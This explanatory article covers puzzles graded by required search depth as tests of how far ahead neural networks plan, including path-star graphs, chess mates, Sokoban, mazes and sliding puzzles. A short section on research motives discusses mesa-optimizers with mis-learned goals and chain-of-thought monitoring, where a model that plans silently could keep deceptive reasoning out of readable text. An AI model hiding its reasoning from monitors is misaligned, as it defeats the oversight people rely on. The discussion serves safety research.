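# Puzzles Graded by Required Search Depth as Tests of How Far Ahead a Neural Network Plans

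## What a depth-graded puzzle test measures

A depth-graded puzzle test estimates how many steps ahead a neural network plans. Researchers collect puzzles whose correct first step is clear only to a solver who looks a known number of steps ahead. They sort the puzzles by that number, called the required depth, and record how often a network gets the first step right at each depth. Plotting success rate against required depth gives the success curve. The depth at which this curve falls to the level of guessing is an imperfect measure of the network's foresight, because factors other than foresight can also raise or lower the curve.

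In a small example, a graph has two paths leading out of its centre, node 7, which are 7–2–9–4 and 7–5–1–8. The network receives the six edges in shuffled order (1–8, 7–2, 9–4, 5–1, 7–5, 2–9), the start (7) and the goal (4). It must name the first node on the path to the goal, which is either 2 or 5. Both nodes have two neighbours, both begin a path of three nodes, and the numbers are arbitrary labels, so a solver that joins no edges can only guess and is right half the time. A solver that joins edges can work back from the goal. Node 4 connects to 9, 9 connects to 2, and 2 connects to the centre, so the answer is 2. Tracing outward from the centre also works, and with only two paths, even tracing the wrong one is enough, because 5–1–8 ends at 8 and leaves 2 by elimination.

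If each path has only two nodes, a single lookup finds the answer, which is the node that shares an edge with the goal. This lookup is a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer without examining as many steps as the puzzle's labeled depth. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) therefore uses only paths of three or more nodes.

The chance of guessing correctly also depends on the number of paths. It is 50 percent with two paths and 10 percent with ten. Xu and colleagues therefore rescale accuracy into a measure they call skill, where 0 is the accuracy expected from guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 75 percent is a skill of 0.5 with two paths and about 0.72 with ten.

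### Four families of puzzle

The graph above is a path-star graph, with several non-branching paths of equal length leading out from one centre and the goal at the end of one of them. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) proposed it in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* as a minimal "lookahead task", in which the solver must work out a later part of the answer before an earlier part. The experimenter sets the puzzle's breadth (the number of paths) and depth (their length) independently.

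In a mate-in-n chess problem, the side to move can checkmate by its nth move however the opponent replies. Because "move" is ambiguous in chess, researchers often count in plies. A ply is one move by one side, so a mate in n takes 2n − 1 plies. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) sorts puzzles from the chess site Lichess into five levels, from mate in one to mate in five. Each of the first four levels has 20,000 positions, and the fifth has 5,000 because deep mates are scarcer.

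Sokoban is a game in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Levels often take dozens of steps to finish, but this solution length can be much larger than the required depth, since recognizing such a push may only require looking a few steps ahead.

Mazes are the most familiar family of these puzzles. The solver must choose a corridor at each junction, and a wrong corridor may run a long way before it ends. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) uses computer-generated mazes on a lattice. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses a related puzzle, a map of terrain tiles in which each tile has an entry penalty that is not given to the network. A low-penalty first tile can lead into a high-penalty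 stretch, so the best first step depends on penalties further along the route.

### Lookahead, plans and search

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output through a fixed stack of layers, with no written intermediate steps. A policy network uses a forward pass to map a position directly to a choice of move. The policy network that researchers have examined most closely for lookahead belongs to Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine usually called Leela. It takes a board position and returns a probability for every legal move. In competition, Leela combines this network with a program that tries out lines of play. Researchers remove that program to test the network itself, so any lookahead the move requires has to happen within the 15 layers of one forward pass.

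It isn't obvious that any does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, set out the alternative: a large collection of heuristics, rules that respond only to the current board. A knight move that attacks two pieces at once is often good, and a network can learn to recognise the geometry without representing anything that happens afterwards. Lookahead, by contrast, is computation about future states that influences the present choice. One of their puzzles makes the difference concrete. White puts a knight on g6, where a pawn captures it, and then mates with a rook on h4. The whole line is three plies long, a mate in two, and on the current board the first move looks like the loss of a knight. (Jenner and colleagues write "move" where chess players would say "ply", so their "3rd move" is White's second.)

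Two more words need definitions, because everyday usage blurs them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, define a plan as "a sequence of future actions". Taken alone that asks for very little, so they add a test of whether a network causally represents its plan:

- A simple model, such as a logistic regression, can read the future actions off the network's internal state with reasonable accuracy.
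- When an experimenter edits the internal state so that this reading changes, the network's later actions change to match.

The second condition is needed because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Search requires more than having a plan. In the same paper, a search algorithm generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates the outcome it predicts for each, and selects the plan with the highest value. A network can therefore have a plan, and even improve it, without searching. Taufeeque and colleagues think their Sokoban network probably does this, but they have low confidence in that conclusion. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead along a single line of play, and leave open whether it compares lines.

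Puzzle scores cannot show whether a network compares alternative paths or follows only one. In the opening example, a solver could work back from node 4 to the centre along a single path, or follow both paths outward and check which one reaches 4. Both methods give the answer 2. A score might reveal the planning horizon, which is the largest number of steps ahead that the network's lookahead reaches, whatever method it uses.

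### The two inferences

A network that does well on puzzles requiring search depth d has a planning horizon of at least d, unless the puzzles allow a shortcut. The test's validity therefore depends on how thoroughly the puzzle-maker has removed shortcuts. Path-star graphs are unusually good for removing them. Xu and colleagues give the paths equal lengths, scramble the node labels and shuffle the edges, and argue that any score above guessing on such a graph must come from multi-step planning. They ask only for the first node. After that node, each path has only one way forward, so a network given credit for the whole path could earn most of it by lookup.

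A network can solve a chess puzzle without searching to the puzzle's full depth. Many mating attacks begin with a check, so a network that favours checks close to the enemy king will solve some mates in two by examining only the current board. A network may also recall a training position that resembles the test position. Razlighi and colleagues tested this by copying the move from the most similar training position, which was right on 18.6 percent of their held-out puzzles, compared with 56 percent for their image model. This rules out simple copying as the main explanation for the model's success, though the model may still rely on a subtler heuristic.

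If a network fails at depth d, its horizon is shorter than d unless something else caused the failure, and there are many other possible causes. In the tests by Razlighi and colleagues, the network answers by marking squares on a picture of the board, and a mark that corresponds to no legal move counts as a failure, regardless of what the network had computed about the position. Failures caused by breadth can also look like failures caused by depth. A small network that Xu and colleagues trained on graphs with ten paths never learned even to name a neighbour of the centre, which takes no foresight.

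Training is a more serious confounder. Bachmann and Nagarajan found networks that failed completely on path-star graphs, and they blame the training method, which reveals earlier nodes of the correct path while the network learns to predict later ones. This lets the network predict the later nodes by lookup and leaves too little training signal for learning the first. Xu and colleagues found that every language model they trained directly on graphs with six-node paths did no better than guessing, yet some models trained only on five-node paths scored well above chance on six-node paths. A low raw score at a given depth therefore doesn't show whether a network is unable to plan that far or only failed to learn to do so in training.

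A network can also look far enough ahead and still give the wrong answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela's policy network favours after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end, sometimes even when it was immediate checkmate. These positions also showed the signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had described, but the late layers had shifted towards safer moves. For these puzzles, it would be a mistake to conclude from the wrong answer that the network's horizon was too short.

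Inferring planning depth from success is easier to make reliable than inferring a lack of it from failure. A puzzle-maker can design out the shortcuts that let a network succeed without looking far enough ahead, at least in an artificial family like the path-star graph. No puzzle design removes all the other causes of failure, because many of them lie in the network's training or in how it turns a computation into an answer. Ruling those out takes further experiments that change the training regime or the answer format, or that examine the internal layers.

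### Three meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use "horizon" for at least three quantities, and a network can have a small value for one and a large value for another.

For a policy network, or a language model that must answer at once, "planning horizon" means how far ahead a single forward pass looks. The number of layers puts some limit on how much sequential computation that pass can do. In recurrent networks, the line between a single pass and longer computation is less clear. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues study runs three layers three times for every action and carries its internal state forward. An experimenter can therefore give it extra thinking steps, in which it processes the same position again without acting, so how far ahead it plans may depend on how many steps it gets.

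A whole system can look deeper than its network does in a single forward pass. A language model can write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that precedes its answer, and use each step as input to the next. A chess engine can wrap its network in a search program. A test that allows a chain of thought therefore measures the system and provides little information about the forward pass. The gap can be large. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) report that Leela's policy network alone reproduced the full solution of 88.6 percent of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, compared with 99.6 percent when Leela used a search program running 400 simulations. On path-star graphs, none of the models that Xu and colleagues trained to answer at once learned to do so from paths of more than five nodes, but models that they taught to write out the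 backward trace solved twenty-step graphs after very little training.

The third quantity, the distance of the outcomes that a network has learned to value, is the easiest to mistake for foresight. In a maze of any size where every square is labeled with its number of steps to the exit, a walker can take a shortest route out by always moving to the adjoining square with the lowest number. The walker never needs to look more than one square ahead, because the labels already contain the long-range information.

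Neural networks can learn to supply such numbers. Ruoss and colleagues trained one to take a chess position and estimate the probability of winning from it, using estimates from Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches. To choose a move, their program runs the network on every position it can reach in one ply and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. The explicit lookahead is one ply, while the outcome that the estimate concerns may lie dozens of moves away. Much of the searching took place earlier, when Stockfish labelled the training data. (The value network may also do some lookahead of its own inside each forward pass. The one-ply figure describes only the procedure around it.)

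In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, the designer often sets this third quantity directly with a discount factor, a number that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. At 0.99 per step, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value, and at 0.9 it keeps almost none. The discount factor determines which outcomes count in training, but not how many steps ahead the trained network computes.

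This matters for the puzzle test because a good learned estimate can act as a shortcut. If a network has met enough positions of a certain kind to have a sound sense of who is winning, it may pick the right first move of a deep combination without representing the combination. Chess, with its recurring patterns, leaves plenty of room for that. A path-star graph with fresh random labels leaves almost none, since no stored estimate can favour node 2 over node 5 in a graph that the network has never seen. (The word has a fourth, more harmless use. Razlighi and colleagues call the number of moves that a model outputs at once its prediction horizon, which is a setting of the model and not a finding about it.)

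### Why researchers want the number

One motive is curiosity about whether networks learn real algorithms or only collections of heuristics. Jenner and colleagues ask this question and suggest that the answer would help people anticipate what future networks can do.

Depth-graded tests can also help researchers study goals. Taufeeque and colleagues cite the worry about "mesa-optimizers", AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The goal such a system learns in training may differ from the one its designers intended, and a system that plans well toward the wrong goal is more troubling than one that merely reacts badly. Researchers can study how goals and plans are stored in a small network that has been shown to plan. For this purpose, the network's inner workings matter more than its score, and a depth-graded test is mainly useful for finding networks and puzzles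 worth examining.

The depth figure matters most in the debate over chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a language model's written reasoning for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. Xu and colleagues argue that monitoring is viable only if models cannot do the same reasoning silently. A model that can plan only a few steps in a single forward pass has to write out a long scheme where people can read it, but one that can plan fifty steps may leave the important part out of its text. The researchers distinguish a model that needs to write out its reasoning from one that merely tends to, because further training could remove the tendency. Based on their measurements, they think current models do need to, at least for complex multi-step tasks. Their evidence comes from path-star graphs, though, and they leave open whether the same limits hold for other kinds of reasoning. This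 use of the test also puts unusual weight on the weaker of the two inferences, the one from failure to inability. If a model failed for some other reason, it would look safer to monitor than it is.

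## How a puzzle is assigned a required depth

A puzzle's required depth depends on the solver's prior knowledge and on which wrong answers it has to rule out, so researchers rarely measure it directly. Instead, they label the puzzle with something easier to compute, such as the length of the shortest solution or the depth setting of a chess engine. Solution length can greatly overstate the required depth, and engine depth can be too high or too low.

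### Solution length

The usual label for a chess problem is its mate distance, the smallest n for which the position is a mate in n. A program that examines every line must search 2n − 1 plies to see the mate. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a mate in five, which requires nine plies.

Proving a mate in five requires searching nine plies, but choosing the first move can require a shallower search. For example, if White is in check and has only one legal move, the first move needs no lookahead. Mate distance is therefore an upper limit on the required depth.

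In a maze, the label is usually the length of the shortest path. Breadth-first search finds it by marking the start 0, its neighbours 1, their unmarked neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the exit. Where squares have different entry costs, Dijkstra's algorithm marks them with total cost instead of step count. On the terrain maps of Razlighi and colleagues, entering floor, mud or sand costs 1, 2 or 4, so the lowest-cost route may not be the one with the fewest steps.

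A longer route through a maze doesn't necessarily require looking further ahead. A corridor of thirty squares with no junctions requires no decisions, and a junction whose wrong branch ends after two squares requires looking two squares ahead, however far away the maze's exit is. Razlighi and colleagues also built a maze that controls the required depth directly. It has two mirror-image corridors of equal length, with a single wall placed one to twelve cells down one of them. The distance to the wall determines how far ahead the solver must look.

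The length of a Sokoban solution can be measured in moves, which count every step the player takes, or in pushes, which count only the steps that shift a box. A player who walks six squares to get behind a box and then pushes it two squares has made eight moves and two pushes. The solution with the fewest moves need not have the fewest pushes, because an extra push sometimes saves a long walk, so a label should state which of the two it minimizes. The number of pushes is closer to the number of real decisions, since a player can always undo a walk but often cannot undo a push. Neither measure shows how soon a bad push can be recognized as a mistake.

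### Lookahead in a graph

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, use a label that depends on the first decision instead of the whole solution. Their puzzle is a directed graph without cycles, in which the solver must name the next node on the way from a start to a goal. They define the lookahead as

L = min{|P|, max_i |S_i|}

where P is the path from the start to the goal, the S_i are the other paths out of the start, which share nothing else with P, and the bars denote length in edges. A solver can find the right first step in two ways. It can follow the correct path until it meets the goal, which takes |P| steps, or it can follow the wrong paths until they have all ended, which takes as many steps as the longest of them. L is the smaller of these two numbers.

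Take a graph that starts at node 20, has its goal at node 3, and contains three paths:

- 20→4→11→7→16→2→9→13→1→18→6→15→3, with twelve edges
- 20→8→17, with two edges
- 20→5, with one edge

One step from the start, the solver reaches nodes 4, 8 and 5. Node 5 isn't the goal and has no outgoing edge, so that path ends there. Two steps from the start, the solver reaches nodes 11 and 17. Node 17 also isn't the goal and has no outgoing edge, which leaves node 4 as the only possible answer. The solver is still far from the goal, node 3, but the puzzle guarantees a path to it, so elimination is enough. In the formula, |P| is 12 and the longest wrong path is 2, so L = min{12, 2} = 2.

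If the path through node 8 were nine edges long, L would be 9. If it were thirty edges long, L would be 12, because the solver would reach the goal before the wrong path ended.

The same label applies to simple proofs. In an example from Saparov and colleagues, Alice is a mammal, and the solver must find the first step in proving that she can shiver. Mammals are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded animals can shiver, so the correct path has two steps. Mammals also have fur, and animals with fur shed, so the wrong path has two steps too. L is therefore 2.

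Even large graphs can have small lookaheads. Saparov and colleagues generated ten million random graphs of 41 nodes and found that L was typically 1 or 2, with values above 6 "astronomically unlikely". They therefore had to construct deeper puzzles. They laid down a chain of L edges from start to goal and attached wrong branches of L or L + 1 edges, so that ruling out the wrong branches was no quicker than finding the goal. They then added nodes and edges to hide giveaways, such as the start being the only node with no incoming edge, and shuffled the node names.

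L measures distance in the graph. A network that joins partial paths in parallel may cover L edges in fewer than L successive operations.

### Edges or nodes

In a path-star graph every path is equally long, so elimination does not shorten the search and L equals the number of edges from the centre to the goal. But papers give the same graph different path lengths. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) measures a path by its number of nodes, including the centre, so its example path 4–8–2–7 has length four although it has three edges. *Semformer* (2024) and *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) do the same. Bachmann and Nagarajan use l for the number of edges when they introduce the task, but for one more than that number when they describe their experiments.

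| Source | What the number counts | Number for a path of five edges |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Nodes after the centre | 5 |
| Saparov and colleagues | Nodes after the centre | 5 |
| Bachmann and Nagarajan, task definition | Edges | 5 |
| Bachmann and Nagarajan, experiments | Nodes, including the centre | 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* | Nodes, including the centre | 6 |
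| *Semformer* | Nodes, including the centre | 6 |
| *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* | Nodes, including the centre | 6 |

A difference of one in how depth is counted matters when networks fail abruptly from one depth to the next. In their experiments, Bachmann and Nagarajan label graphs with four edges per path as length 5, so these graphs correspond to the depth-4 graphs of Xu and colleagues, not the depth-5 ones.

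Even the number of edges can overstate the required depth by one. On a five-edge path, a solver that works back from the goal reaches the first node after the centre in four lookups. A fifth lookup would only confirm that this node is connected to the centre, so a network could learn to skip it if all the training graphs have paths of the same length.

### Search effort and engine depth

Another way to grade a puzzle is to run a search program on it and count the positions, or nodes, that the program expands before it finds the answer. This count measures total work, which depends on the breadth of the search as well as its depth. A program that searches outward from the centre of a path-star graph examines up to 30 nodes whether the graph has ten paths of three nodes or two paths of fifteen. The count also depends on the program, since one that works backward from the goal examines only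 about three nodes in the first graph and fifteen in the second.

Engine users sometimes relate a search's node count to its depth, d, by taking the dth root of the node count. The result, the effective branching factor, is roughly the number of moves considered per ply. According to the Stockfish FAQ, it falls to about 1.5 for Stockfish 15.1 at high depths, although most positions offer 20 to 40 legal moves.

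Razlighi and colleagues take depth itself as the label. They run Stockfish 19 on each of their 10,000 test puzzles at increasing depths, up to 30, and record the shallowest depth at which the engine's best move is the puzzle's answer. This works even for puzzles that win material and never reach checkmate. The results are heavily lopsided:

| Shallowest successful engine depth | Puzzles |
|---|---|
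| 1 | 7,748 |
| 2–3 | 1,246 |
| 4–5 | 537 |
| 6–9 | 317 |
| 10–30 | 145 |

On the remaining seven puzzles, Stockfish never chose the recorded answer.

The three quarters of puzzles graded "depth 1" may need more than one step of lookahead, because a depth 1 search can still follow a long exchange of pieces. If a queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends, a program that stopped after one ply would score the capture as winning a free pawn. Chess engines avoid such blunders with quiescence search, which keeps following captures until the position is quiet. *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999), a set of UC Irvine lecture notes, describes a version that scores the position, tries every capture, and repeats the procedure after each one. It has no depth limit and stops only when no worthwhile captures remain.

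The score at the end of such a line also reflects earlier searches. Stockfish scores positions with a small neural network, which its developers trained on evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth", according to *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. The engine can prefer a move at depth 1 because those earlier searches gave similar positions high scores.

Razlighi and colleagues compared a simple rule with Stockfish at depth 1. The rule plays checkmate if it can, otherwise the best capture, and otherwise a check. It found only 42.3 percent of the answers that Stockfish found.

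High labels are unreliable because they can overstate the required depth. Stockfish discards most branches early, searches others to a reduced depth, and extends lines that look important, such as checks. Its developers acknowledge that it can miss a short mate until it reaches a high depth, whereas a plain search of every move would find the mate sooner. A mate in three, which takes five plies, could therefore get a label well above 5. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* calls the depth figure "nominal". Engines also prune differently, so labels from different engines are not comparable. In *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?*, the forum contributor syzygy (2023) calls depth "a mostly meaningless number" for comparing engines.

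A smaller problem is that the labelling rule records the first depth at which the engine picks the correct answer, even if the engine picks a different one at the next depth. A lucky early choice then counts as a shallow solution. A stricter rule would require the engine to keep the correct answer at every greater depth.

The labels correlate with difficulty to some extent. The 462 puzzles labeled 6 or higher have a mean Lichess rating of 2232, compared with 1649 for the others, so people find them much harder. Engine depth is useful for sorting chess puzzles from shallow to deep, but a label of 8 is poor evidence that a solver must look exactly eight plies ahead.

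### Sliding puzzles with certified lengths

The depth an engine assigns to a puzzle depends on the shortcuts in its search, but for some puzzles the required depth can be proved. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026) tested language models on boards for which the length of the shortest solution is known exactly. Each board is a 4×4 grid with numbered tiles, one blank and up to three fixed blocked cells. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank, and the goal is to put the tiles in order.

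The proof uses a distance estimate, h. For each tile, Cheng and Ling count the steps from its current cell to its goal cell, going around blocked cells but ignoring the other tiles, and add up the results. One move shifts one tile by one cell, so it lowers h by at most 1. A board with h = 40 therefore needs at least 40 moves. If someone also finds a 40-move solution, the shortest solution is exactly 40 moves long.

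Cheng and Ling generate such boards by starting from the solved position and making random moves, each of which must raise h by 1. Forty of these moves produce a board with h = 40, and playing them in reverse solves it in 40 moves. A second program checked the proofs for all 400 boards.

The main set has 320 boards, with 80 each at lengths 10, 20, 30 and 40, and equal numbers of boards with zero, one, two and three blocked cells. Another 80 boards have lengths 50 and 60, all with two or three blocked cells. Seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted every board three times, for 8,400 answers. Each model received the starting board and the goal and had to return the complete move list in a single response, without tools or feedback.

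Cheng and Ling's joint score is the product of three factors. Reliability is the share of answers in which every move is legal. Coordination is the share of those answers that end at the goal. Economy is the shortest possible solution length divided by the length of the model's solution, averaged over the solved boards. The first five columns of figures below cover lengths 10 to 40.

| Model | Reliability | Coordination | Economy | Joint score | Shortest solution found | Solved at lengths 50–60 |
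|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.830 | 0.830 | 26.7% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.807 | 0.807 | 24.0% | 100% |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.745 | 0.745 | 10.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 0.558 | 0.466 | 0% | 64.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 0.541 | 0.456 | 0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% | 0.629 | 0.377 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 0.615 | 0.344 | 0.8% | 11.7% |

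The three strongest models solved every board, but less efficiently as the boards got longer. Astra's economy fell from 0.820 at length 30 to 0.630 at length 40, and at lengths 50 and 60 its solutions averaged 71 moves more than necessary. The weaker models reached the goal less often as the boards got longer. Haiku 4.5's coordination fell from 80.4 percent at length 10 to 31.9 percent at length 40. The drop beyond length 40 is harder to interpret because the longest boards also have more blocked cells.

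These solution lengths are exact, but the required depth may be much smaller because of how Cheng and Ling built the boards. Every board has a shortest solution in which each move lowers h, so a solver could try the rule "make a move that lowers h", which needs one step of lookahead.

On some boards this rule is sufficient. If the blank starts on a solved board without blocked cells and makes ten moves without visiting any cell twice, ten tiles end up one cell from home, so h is 10 and the shortest solution has ten moves. At each point in that solution, the tile that belongs in the blank cell is next to it, and moving any other tile raises h. Following the rule therefore solves the board in ten moves with only one step of lookahead.

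Longer boards cannot all be so easy. With at most 15 tiles, a total distance of 40 means that some tiles are at least three cells from home. Two or three moves may then lower h, and one of them may lead to a position where every move raises it. To choose correctly, the solver has to look far enough ahead to see that the wrong move leads to a dead end, as it does when ruling out branches in a graph. That could take two moves or twenty, and Cheng and Ling do not measure the number. They do call their boards a "restricted family" that leaves out the need to move away from the goal temporarily. Running the one-step rule on all 400 boards would show how many need a deeper search.

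The models evidently did not follow this rule consistently. A solution in which every move lowers h is a shortest solution, yet even Astra found a shortest solution in only about a quarter of its attempts. Solving a 60-move board is also weak evidence that a model plans 60 moves ahead. A solver can put the tiles in place a few at a time with short, inefficient sequences of moves, and the models' long solutions are consistent with this approach. Cheng and Ling also don't report switching off hidden reasoning, and a model that writes a move list runs at least one forward pass per move. The scores therefore measure the whole system, including any hidden reasoning and the repeated forward passes.

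### Equally good answers

A depth label assumes that a puzzle has only one correct first step. Path-star graphs always meet this condition, because only one path ends at the goal. Lichess puzzles almost always do too, because the site requires the solver's first move to be unique. Razlighi and colleagues checked this with Stockfish, counting a second move as equally good if it kept a forced mate or, where there was no mate, lost at most five percentage points of winning probability. They found such a move in 0.2 percent of starting positions. Some mate-in-one puzzles are exceptions, and six of the seven puzzles that got no engine-depth label had a second, equally good checkmate.

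Mazes with open areas can have far more ties. One map that Razlighi and colleagues used has 168 shortest routes, each 17 moves long. Scoring that accepted only one of them would mark the other 167 wrong, so Razlighi and colleagues accept any optimal route. Similarly, Saparov and colleagues accept any next node that lies on some path to the goal.

Accepting ties fixes the scoring but makes guessing easier. In one Connect Four position that Razlighi and colleagues show, six of the seven columns preserve a forced win, so a random choice succeeds 86 percent of the time, regardless of how many moves the win takes. The chance level must therefore account for the number of acceptable first steps in each puzzle. Ties can also lower the required depth. If every available first step begins a shortest route, the solver doesn't need to look ahead at all.

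### Breadth at a fixed depth

Two puzzles with the same depth label can differ enormously in how many lines of play the solver faces. A mate in three takes five plies. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines. If the attacker considers only three checks at each turn and the defender always has a single legal reply, there are 27 lines.

Breadth matters more for some solving methods than for others. Xu and colleagues compare three ways to solve a path-star graph with k paths of m edges. Following all the paths outward at once takes m successive steps, but the solver must keep track of k positions. Following them one at a time takes up to k × m steps. Working back from the goal takes m steps whatever k is, so extra paths only add irrelevant edges to the list the solver must read.

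Depth and breadth need separate labels, and the total size of the graph is a poor substitute for either. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reached a skill of 0.98 on 51-node graphs with ten paths of five edges, but it did no better than guessing on 13-node graphs with two paths of six edges.

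## Path-star graphs and why next-token training fails on them

Path-star graphs let researchers distinguish a network that cannot look far enough ahead from one whose training gave it too little to learn from. Networks trained to predict the next token guess at random on graphs whose paths have only four edges, while similar networks trained with a different objective solve the same graphs almost perfectly.

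Bachmann and Nagarajan write each puzzle as a sequence of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The small graph with the paths 7–2–9–4 and 7–5–1–8 would contain:

- Edges, in random order: 1→8, 7→2, 9→4, 5→1, 7→5, 2→9
- Start and goal: 7, 4
- Answer: 7, 2, 9, 4

Every edge lists the node nearer the centre first. The answer is the whole path, and the network writes it one node at a time. The opening 7 only repeats the start. The network's only decision is which node to write next, since edges lead from 7 to both 2 and 5. After it writes 2, a single edge leads out of each node, so it can look up 2→9 and then 9→4. Working back from the goal involves no decision, because only one edge leads into each node.

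In their experiments, Bachmann and Nagarajan drew node labels at random from 100 numbers and trained each network on 200,000 graphs. The test graphs had the same number of paths and the same path length as the training graphs, so failures could not be due to an unfamiliar graph size. Path lengths below count the centre node, as in these experiments, so a path of length 5 has four edges.

### How the training signal disappears

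Language models usually learn by next-token prediction with teacher forcing. At each position in a training text, the network predicts the next token from the correct text up to that point, rather than from its own earlier predictions.

Suppose a path of length 5 runs from the centre through nodes A, B and C to the goal. When the network predicts B, teacher forcing has already supplied A, so the network only needs to find the edge leading out of A and copy the node at its other end. It can predict C from B, and the goal from C, in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

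The network learns to copy easily, and after that it learns nothing more from predicting B, C and the goal. It can still learn from predicting A, but that takes three lookups back from the goal, and the only feedback is whether the final result was right.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this feedback gives the network too little to learn from. Suppose a network chooses among ten possible lookup rules at each of the three steps. Only one of the 1,000 combinations gives the right answer, and the rest do no better than guessing, so training has no partial success to build on. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the path. They concede that a network inclined to repeat one rule at every step would have only ten options to try.

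At test time, the network is not given the correct nodes. It picks a neighbour of the centre at random and follows that path to its end, so with k paths it is right about 1/k of the time. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 large, a pretrained language model that OpenAI released in 2019, under four kinds of training.

| Graph | Guessing | Next-token training | First node only | All nodes at once | Reversed path |
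|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of length 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of length 10 | 50% | – | – | 98.8% | – |
| 2 paths of length 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of length 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of length 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of length 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Next-token training fails with other networks too. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and Mamba, a recurrent alternative. On graphs with up to ten paths, both scored within two percentage points of guessing. For the networks that take less compute, training for as many as 500 passes through the data did not help.

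Bachmann and Nagarajan checked that the networks were copying by supplying a random neighbour of the centre as the first node. On graphs with up to ten paths, the networks followed that neighbour's path to its end at least 95.9 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When given the correct first node, the small transformer completed paths of up to length 40 with hardly any loss of accuracy. Small errors accumulating along the path therefore did not cause the networks' failures.

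For the "first node only" column, Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path from the training target. This left nothing to copy, but GPT-2 large still did no better than guessing. The first-node problem is evidently hard to learn by itself, and copying does harm by using up the supervision that the rest of the path could have provided.

### The comparison with parity

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal reason why the first node is hard to learn. It proves that any method for finding this node can also compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Parity is notoriously hard for networks that learn by gradual adjustment, because flipping any single bit reverses the answer, so a network that uses only some of the bits does no better than one that ignores them all.

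The proof turns a string of bits into a graph with two paths. The centre is node 0, with edges to 1 and −1. The first bit sets the next pair of edges. If it is 0, they run straight on, from 1 to 2 and from −1 to −2. If it is 1, they cross, from 1 to −2 and from −1 to 2. Each later bit sets the following pair in the same way. The goal is the last positive node.

For the string 1, 0, 1, the goal is node 4 and the path to it is 0, 1, −2, −3, 4. The two crossings cancel out, so the first step goes to node 1, which indicates an even number of ones. Changing the last bit to 0 leaves one crossing, so the first step toward node 4 goes to node −1.

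Researchers conjecture that the data and computation needed to learn parity grow exponentially with the length of the string. If so, finding the first node should become very hard on long paths when the network receives no other supervision. This explains less of the difficulty on short paths. A path of length 5 encodes only three bits, whose parity is a simple function, so some of the difficulty must come from elsewhere, such as having to discover the lookup rule.

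Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, tested the related idea that the task is hard because the answer depends entirely on one token, the goal. If so, naming several nodes of the correct path in the question should help. It did help on small graphs, but naming one randomly chosen node of the path as the target worked better, even though the answer still depended on a single token. Frydenlund considers the result inconclusive because the extra nodes may also have added noise.

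### Training objectives that restore the signal

Several other training objectives provide the missing signal without making the test easier. The network must still find the correct first node before writing any other part of the path, so success shows that it looked ahead.

The simplest is the "all nodes at once" method in the table. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier nodes with placeholders, so the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 large then solved four of the six graph types. During training, its accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests it learned to work backward. But the method is hard to learn from. The small transformer succeeded only on graphs with two paths of length 5, and Mamba failed on every graph type. In most of the failures, the network could not fit its training graphs.

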